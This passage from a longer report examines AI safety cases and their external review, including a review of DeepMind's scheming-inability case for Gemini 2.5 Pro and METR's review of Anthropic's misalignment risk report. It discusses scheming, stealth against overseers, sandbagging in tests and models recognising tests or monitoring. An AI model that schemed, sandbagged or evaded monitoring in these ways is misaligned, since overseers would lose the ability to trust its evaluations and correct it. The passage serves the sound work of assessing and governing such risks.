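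Finally, they recommend testing the diagrams in randomised trials with the intended readers, and keeping the designers out of the feedback rounds. They have not yet tested their own diagram this way. One risk to test for is that readers mentally average the four ratings, so that good evidence seems to make up for a weak argument.

A diagram of confidence also leaves out what happens if the case is wrong. For the example above, a short written summary could read: "We are 95% confident that the system has at most one accident in a million missions. If we are wrong, it could have one in 100 missions. Allowing for both possibilities, the risk on an early mission is about one in 2,000." The next sentence should name the largest doubt and what would resolve it.

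### Checking that the decision-maker understands

A reader may not understand the case even if the report is clear. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) proposed that decision-makers should have to show that they understand the case. They argue that a good safety case is no longer reliable evidence that its writers understood the system, because companies are in a hurry and AI can produce documents that look coherent when nobody understands them.

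Their method uses two documents. Technical experts write one of them, the Understanding Basis, which contains the safety case and explains why it gives enough understanding for the decision. It also lists simplifications that are not strictly true but are accurate enough to be useful, such as treating flights as independent demands. The experts also compare the case with outside knowledge and explain any surprising differences.

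The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to do five things:

- trace the reasoning
- explain it in their own words
- predict how the case would change if, say, some evidence turned out to be weaker
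- challenge it
- say how it could be revised

The proposed tests include defending the case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

Nobody can master every detail of a large case, so decision-makers may rely on experts, provided the decision-makers explain why that trust is justified. They also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. An executive who does not know how a test works, for example, may need only its result. If the decision depends on something they do not understand, they must learn it, justify relying on someone else, or not decide. The verdict on their understanding is "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient".

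A small team spent 12 weeks trying the method on an invented company that wanted an AI coding agent to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. The team could not justify deploying the agent as first planned, so they added safeguards and changed the decision from whether to deploy it to the less critical one of whether to invest in better controls and gather evidence for a later decision. Preparing the personal statements also made team members notice gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis.

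This is encouraging, but the company was fictional, and part of the benefit may have come from 12 weeks of close attention to one case. Nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding that the team designed, so there is no evidence that they can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a case from one who has only prepared well. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how to judge a long chain of trust, in which a chief executive relies on the technology chief, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each link might look reasonable, but the chief executive could still sign without being able to say what would make the case fail.

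## Two external reviews of AI companies' safety arguments

Some AI companies now publish structured arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and outsiders have started to review them. In April 2026, a team used Assurance 2.0 to review a safety case from Google DeepMind. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report from Anthropic.

### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

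Google DeepMind published its case in May 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had the wrong aims, it lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm. They did not try to show that it had the right aims, which would have been harder.

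The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in).
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the only doubt is whether they are. DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests that it released for others to use.

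The case looks robust because the model needs to lack only one of the two abilities. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the assessor can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. But if a single problem could spoil both sets of tests, the figure might be no higher than 80%. The assessor also has to be confident in the first premise. If that confidence is 50%, the argument supports only 48% confidence in its conclusion, even using the 96% figure.

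### How the team worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. The team had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield helped choose the methods, so the project was partly a trial of Assurance 2.0 by one of its inventors.

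The members first studied the method. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, which kept them from influencing one another. Next they examined the purpose and scope of the case, checked its structure and logic, and wrote their own description of the system it covered. They brainstormed ways the model could contribute to severe harm and worked out four in detail. They then split up to check the cited literature, weigh the test results and look for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails.

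The team's pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the eventual findings. But the members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so an ordinary careful reading might not have been enough. When the team went back to its early notes, it also found several significant doubts that nobody had developed during the structured work. One was that the case addresses whether the model could scheme, but not how likely it would be to try. Another was that the case treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing.

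The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their time reconstructing what they thought a complete case would contain.

### An unclear top claim

The top claim is that model X in deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers had trouble with almost every part of it:

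| Wording | What was unclear |
|---|---|
| "Model X" | Whether this means only the language model, or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards |
| "Deployment Y" | Whether "internal deployment" covers only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| "Could not" | Whether this is absolute, since the paper's summary has "almost certainly incapable" |
| "Severe harm" | How much harm counts as severe |

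In another paper, DeepMind researchers had written that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That may be right politically, but an assessor still needs a definition. The reviewers therefore drew on a New York law and a British government scale to define a severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

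The reviewers also could not tell what decision the case was meant to support. DeepMind cited it in the document that accompanied the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepMind's safety framework describes this area of work as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to preventing regulation, and then applied the standard appropriate to a deployment decision. This was a fair way to test whether the case could support one. But if DeepMind meant the paper only as research, many of the gaps are not faults in it. The reviewers themselves attribute these gaps to the state of the field.

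To decide how rigorous the case needed to be, the reviewers considered the three factors that car engineers use to set assurance levels. Severity was high by definition. Exposure could be high if staff across Google used the model, and controllability was uncertain. They concluded that the case needed to be very rigorous, but found that it had no target for reducing risk and no hazard log.

The case was also meant to hold for only about four months, and only for the model's immediate successors. DeepMind did not tie this period to anything measurable, such as a test score that would end it. The reviewers considered this a fundamental concern because the case relied on the model lacking commercially useful abilities. A model that plans creatively and understands its situation is a better assistant, so the company was working to build those abilities.

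Some of the missing material may exist inside Google. The team could say only that DeepMind had not published it, so these findings are weaker than the ones about the argument itself.

### The premise about human oversight

DeepMind argued that a model would need top human-level stealth to sabotage or take over the company. Its reason was that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled human employees from doing so, and a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill. The diagram of the argument labels the evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with no worked examples or data, and called it an intuitive analogy.

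They then looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm, and put forward two:

- On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

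Nobody in either incident needed any stealth. People had access to an important system, and the ordinary controls failed.

CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents at other companies, so DeepMind could reply that its oversight is better, or that its case is about deliberate harm. DeepMind would have to describe that oversight to support the first reply, and the reviewers could not find a description in the paper. The second reply would only work if DeepMind narrowed its top claim. The paper's text often refers to severe harm "via scheming", but the reviewers understood that DeepMind intended the broader wording in the diagram.

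A narrower claim would not entirely remove the problem, because controls that miss a serious mistake might also miss a deliberate act that looks like one. The incidents don't establish how often this would happen, but they show that the premise needs evidence about particular controls, not just a general impression of how companies supervise their staff.

One of the counter-cases develops this criticism. An AI system can work much faster than a person and produce more than people can review, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. The people overseeing it may get tired or come to trust it too much. Past success in supervising employees is therefore limited evidence about supervising a model, even at a company where no employee has ever caused severe harm.

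### What the tests could support

Two members of the team weighed the test results by comparing likelihoods. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the broader claims that it lacked these abilities in real use. The case depends on the broader claims, which are useful claims that go beyond the measured ones.

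The two members said the exercise had forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommended it only if time permits. They may be underrating it a little, since the team's own main findings include the weak support for the broader claims. Still, a reviewer could probably reach the same result by asking in ordinary words what each test shows about real use.

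The support is weak partly because the model may have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in the tests. Sandbagging could spoil both sets of tests at once, which threatens the argument's advantage of needing the model to lack only one ability. The reviewers criticise the absence of a "proof" that the model was not sandbagging. This asks too much, since no assurance case can prove that, but they could reasonably have asked DeepMind for evidence that sandbagging was unlikely.

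Another counter-case is that tests of the finished model are not enough without evidence about the organisation and how it develops its models. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general, pointing out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. DeepMind could answer that if a model lacks a necessary ability, it doesn't matter how it was built. This is correct, but the tests were only weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, so other evidence would have helped.

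DeepMind had listed some defeaters of its own case and acknowledged that they were important, but expected the case to hold in the near future anyway. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind regarded them as acceptable residual doubts. They found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why these were acceptable, so they treated the defeaters as open and did not calculate confidence in the top claim. This follows Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of checking soundness first.

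The team concluded that the case had "important gaps and shortcomings" for a decision of this kind. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for setting out the argument unusually clearly. The weak premise would have been much harder to find without the diagram.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low".

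The section on misalignment has eight main claims:

| Subject | Claims |
|---|---|
| Abilities | 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Aims | 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| | 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely |
| | 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low |
| Safeguards | 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 2 or 4 |
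| | 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| Completeness | 7. The threat modelling is sufficient |
| Deliberate misuse of training | 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low |

This case is broader than DeepMind's because it does not depend only on what the models cannot do. A model with strong covert capabilities would still cause no catastrophe if its aims were good or the safeguards worked. Claim 7 is the familiar sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete.

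Many of the claims express probabilities in words, which makes it hard to check how they combine. Claim 3, for example, rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the models, and an assessment of their alignment. Two of these make the problem "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", yet the conclusion is "very unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.5%, but that is justified only if the lines of evidence are independent. If they would all miss the same problem, its probability could be as high as 20%, about 40 times higher.

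Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. This would weaken the evidence about the models' aims. Anthropic adds that the models may also understand more than it thinks about how people monitor them, which could weaken confidence in the safeguards.

### METR's verdict

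METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The reviewers judged the conclusion separately from the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

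Of the eight claims, METR relied mostly on the first. It gave little weight to the claims about aims and safeguards, which were supposed to provide further layers of protection.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could easily have overestimated the safeguards.

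METR's verdict applies only to the misalignment section. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic reported that its filters had not run on a large number of contractors' conversations for 11 months. A reader who saw only the headline that METR agreed the risk was low might not realise that the review did not cover that section.

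### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the October review, but made no redactions. After feedback from the company, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, but did not change its conclusions.

This is reassuring about the October review but less reassuring about the arrangement, because the public would not see a review that a company had vetoed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. Anthropic decides whether METR gets access, and a reviewer who expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism. The harsh wording of the October verdict is some evidence that METR did not hold back.

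Access has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), the company also answered more than two dozen questions. The October reviewers had less access. Five days before their review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like that of employees, but the reviewers had started under the earlier terms.

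A review can also lead to changes in the report. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR then published an updated verdict that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. This resembles the exchange the reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted.

Anthropic replied publicly to another piece of METR's work, a November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder for others to check. He defended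 the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The terms of the work did at least allow METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

### Comparing the two reviews

| | Review of DeepMind's case | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Published documents | Anthropic's internal Risk Report |
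| Company's role | Clarified the top claim and could comment on a draft | Commented on the review and could redact or veto it |
| Approach | Assurance 2.0, with counterexamples and counter-cases | A lightweight review of one section |
| Verdict on the argument | Important gaps and shortcomings | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| Verdict on the conclusion | None | Probably right that the risk was low |

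The reviewers of DeepMind's case examined the argument more thoroughly than METR did. Anyone can look up the CrowdStrike outage and decide whether it refutes the premise about oversight. METR's judgement about monitoring is harder to check because it depends on examples that the public cannot see. However, reviewers could not have found those examples by studying published documents.

METR's verdict is more useful to decision-makers because it includes an estimate of the risk. The review of DeepMind's case shows that the argument is not good enough, but not whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Its reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find flaws but a poor way to estimate how likely harm is.

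### When the conclusion is probably true but the argument is inadequate

METR's two answers are consistent, because a reviewer can have reasons to believe a conclusion that don't come from the argument under review. METR has tested many AI models, so it had its own evidence about what they can do.

The review's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk concerns how well the report distinguishes high risk from low. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the risk is low. If the company would reach the verdict "low" with probability 95% when the risk is low and 70% when it is high, the report raises the assessor's confidence only to 92.4%. If the probability of a "low" verdict when the risk is high were 10% instead, confidence would rise to 98.8%. The assessor agrees with the company in both cases, but in the first the report adds little to the confidence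 the assessor already had.

The difference matters more as models improve. In this invented example, a model can cause a catastrophe only if it has the necessary abilities and the other protections (good aims and safeguards) fail:

| Confidence that the model lacks the abilities | Confidence that the other protections would work | Confidence that there will be no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
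| 95% | 95% | 99.75% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% | 97.5% |

Weak protections make little difference to the result for the less capable model in the first two rows, and a reviewer could honestly call the risk low in both. For the more capable model, the result is either 80% or 97.5%, depending on the protections. A company that takes "the risk is low" as approval of its safeguards may not discover how much weak protections matter until it has built the more capable model.

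A decision-maker who accepts a system mainly because of what it cannot do should therefore make that acceptance conditional on the system's abilities. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend stating in advance what would trigger a new assessment, such as a model update or a jump in test results.

Even then, people may disagree about whether a trigger has been reached. METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
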